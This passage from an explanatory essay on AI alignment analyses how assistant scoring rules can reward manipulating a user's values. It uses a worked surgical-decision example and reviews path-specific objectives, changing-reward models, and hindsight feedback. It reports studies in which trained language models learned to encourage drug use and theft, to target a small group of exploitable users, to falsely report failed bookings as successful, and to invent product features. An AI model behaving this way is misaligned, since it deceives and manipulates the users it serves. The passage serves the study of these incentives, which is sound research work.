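Default-action scoring can still give the assistant a reason to change Ana's values. Suppose she distrusts the assistant so much that hearing the true rate leaves her belief at 5%. If her W is 120 on the day, she consents and the score is −14. If the assistant shows her enough frightening pictures to raise her W to 250, she expects a harm of 12.5 and declines, and the score is 0. The assistant therefore scores higher by scaring her into the decision that her own values support.

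The diagram shows why. Ana's W affects the score by determining both how good each result is for her and which result she chooses. Default-action scoring holds W fixed only in measuring how good the result is, so a path remains from the assistant's action through her W and her choice to the score.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, block both routes. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action could easily harm it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designers replace the delicate part everywhere in the model with the value it would have had under the default, then compute the score.

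For Ana, this means using a W of 120 both to predict her choice and to judge the result. Showing her the frightening pictures then scores −14, the same as saying nothing, because Ana would consent if her W were 120 and she believed the 5% figure.

In an illustration by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. If the designers score every plan as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the agent goes the long way. If the person has fallen in for another reason, the agent takes the short way.

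An agent with the path-specific objective has no incentive to manipulate people, but it also has no incentive to avoid changing their values by accident. In Ana's case, telling her the rate scores 0. Telling her the rate and talking her out of music also scores 0, because the calculation assumes that her W is still 120 and that she declines surgery. In fact she has the surgery, which is worth −14 by her default values. Default-action scoring would have penalized this. Designers therefore have to choose between default-action scoring, which sometimes rewards manipulating Ana for her own good, and the path-specific objective, which ignores the harm when the assistant changes her values by accident.

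Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove stability, and it did not hold in their own experiment, which simulated recommenders serving ten types of user who became more interested in whatever they saw. Users' preferences drifted less with path-specific objectives than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even recommendations chosen at random caused some drift.

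### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the default. Designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, use a rule of thumb for how the delicate part usually changes, or freeze that part at its present value. Simulation is the most principled option but requires a good model of the whole system.

The value the designers choose for Ana's W can determine whether she learns the truth. If they freeze it at 40, all three actions score 2 under a path-specific objective, because with W at 40 she has the operation whether or not she knows the rate. The assistant then has no reason to tell her. If they use 120, the value she would reach by herself, telling her scores 0 and saying nothing scores −14.

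"Doing nothing" is a clear default for an assistant that Ana has never used, but much less clear for one she has talked to every day for five years, because its sudden silence would affect her too. Nobody can observe what Ana would be like if she had never had an assistant. In *Path-Specific Objectives*, the default also starts afresh from the person's current state at each decision, so a shift that the assistant accidentally causes in March is part of the baseline in April. This is another form of the drift that can occur when a person approves one small step at a time.

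Another problem is that experiments don't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, for much the same reason that no trial could show what Ana would choose if she were informed but kept her uninformed values. Designers can calculate the effects in a simulation, where they know the equations, but the result is only as accurate as the simulated Ana.

### When people's values can change

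Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person as moving between mental states, each with its own evaluation of what the AI does. They compare eight rules for deciding which state's evaluation should count and find a serious flaw in each.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it +100 each time. If Bob's values at each moment determine the score, converting him produces a net gain from the third round. If only his final values count, it produces a net gain immediately. Scoring by his initial values protects him, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded them. In that case, the AI would keep him a conspiracy theorist and convert him again if he ever recovered.

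Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that serving a person's initial values can also harm that person. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. With encouragement from an AI he becomes one and finds that he hates it. An AI that serves his initial values keeps encouraging him. So does an AI that uses default-action scoring, because without the AI he would never have become a poet and would still have the ambition.

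Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring by a single *privileged* set of values, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. A definition of Ana's volition would be another example. They don't object to this if the chosen values lead to good behaviour, but someone has to justify the choice. The problem in Derek's case can also arise here, since serving the privileged values can turn him into someone who rejects them.

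The most cautious rule they propose lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. Under this rule, the AI can't act in Bob's case. The rule can also forbid the AI from telling Ana the truth, because the mental states in their model include beliefs as well as preferences. With a W of 120 and a belief of 5%, Ana rates the surgery at 10 − 6 = 4 and declining at 0. Her uninformed self would therefore veto the information that leads her to decline.

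This is a good reason to keep B and W separate when designing an objective. If a model combines them, correcting a mistake and manipulating someone both count as influence, so a rule against influence forbids both. Separating them lets designers protect W and still reward the assistant for telling Ana the truth.

Separating them doesn't settle which changes in W are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the same influence look desirable. Suppose Bob's AI plays him classical music, which he finds dull at first and later loves. The numbers could be identical, but few people would object. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that alignment should focus mainly on how people's values develop, and that changes in those values should be well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These are sensible aims, but applying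 them requires the same judgements about good and bad reasons for changing one's mind.

### Evidence that training finds these incentives

A diagram shows what would raise a system's score, but not whether the system will learn to do it in training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users who wanted emotional support, travel bookings, advice or political discussion. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft when the user wanted encouragement, and to report failed bookings as successful.

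In another test, only 2% of the simulated users seeking support rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from hints in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have revealed the problem. Adding safety training or filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

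These experiments show that training can find and exploit weak points in people's feedback. They are weaker evidence about changing what people want, because many of the simulated users already wanted what the model encouraged. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead measured how conversations with a model changed real people's beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. As in the decision-aid trials, a change in someone's behaviour could come from either B or W.

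Making a system consider only the near future is one possible safeguard. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyses an adviser that earns approval in each round and can make a person more reliant on its advice. In a worked example, the best strategy over 15 rounds is to answer questions, but over 16 rounds it is to build up reliance first. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes that incentive. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon can make other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait, for example, pays off immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a recommender that looks further ahead has less reason to use it. Oberman assumes that the person's goals stay the same and leaves changes in them to future work.

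### Asking people after they see the consequences

None of these scoring rules is easy to use in training, because each requires a model of the person. It is simpler to give people better information before asking them to judge. Companies commonly train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge the assistant's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People usually judge an answer before they know how the advice turns out, so an assistant can get favorable judgments by making them too optimistic.

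*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the evaluator's judgement. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, a separate model simulates the consequences, and then an evaluator judges the conversation. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its most important property is that it doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't improve its score by making the outcomes sound better.

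Their main test was a shop with three products. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask. They trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons per task, using a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the evaluator and simulate the consequences. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' choices fell. In one case, a customer needed an 8K television, but the shop had none. The assistant trained with immediate feedback said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

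They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the assistant twice, before and after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. A purchase that failed the requirement had a value of −1, and buying nothing had a value of 0. A suitable purchase had a value of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

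| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the customer's choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that asking better-informed people can change what an assistant learns to do, and that even simulated information helps. The method approximates asking what Ana would want if she knew the true complication rate, except that people are told the consequences instead.

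The approximation can fail to serve someone's volition because an assistant might change what the person wants before they rate it. For example, it might persuade a customer that resolution doesn't matter and still get a high rating, since the rating comes from the person it has persuaded. In the terms of Ana's table, hindsight corrects B but takes W from after the action. The study couldn't show whether an assistant had changed what anyone wanted, because the researchers gave the shoppers their requirements.

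Evaluators who see only one result of each conversation also don't learn the odds. In training, they chose the better of two conversations. Because most operations go well, a conversation that led Ana to have surgery would usually beat one that led her to decline. As with the choice of a fully informed Ana, this could favour an operation that isn't worth the risk. Showing evaluators many simulated results at once would help.

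Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so an assistant that scared them away from a good purchase would get no complaints from them. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that decisions with many stages and a long chain of consequences would require a more adaptive simulation.

### The node that the diagram takes as given

*Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a 2026 proposal for personal AI agents, describes incentive analysis with causal influence diagrams as descriptive, because it starts from a graph that someone has already drawn. Everitt and colleagues say that relying on such a graph is less of a problem when its arrows follow from how designers built the system. The arrow from Ana's recorded values to the assistant's score does follow from the design, but the arrows representing Ana's own thinking do not.

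If the modeller misrepresents the person in the graph, the analysis will give a clear answer to the wrong question. If the graph has one node for expected harm, W × B, and the designers protect that node, a path-specific objective gives the assistant no reason to tell her the true rate. If they leave her values out of the graph, the path test finds no incentive to change them. The test also covers only causal influence, so it would miss the way an AI's behaviour could affect the hypothetical person in Christiano's definition.

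Even if the definition is correct, the assistant must be scored on an estimate of Ana's volition. The W she would have had under the default depends on her background factors and the default, so the assistant's actual actions can't change it. But if the designers estimate it from what Ana says next month, the assistant can change its score by influencing what she says.

Using only evidence from before the assistant acted would close that path, but the assistant could then never learn from anything Ana told it later. Suppose Ana says next month that she has given up the violin. She may have decided this for herself, or the assistant may have talked her into it. Her words would be the same either way, but the designers need to know which happened before they let her statement change the estimate.
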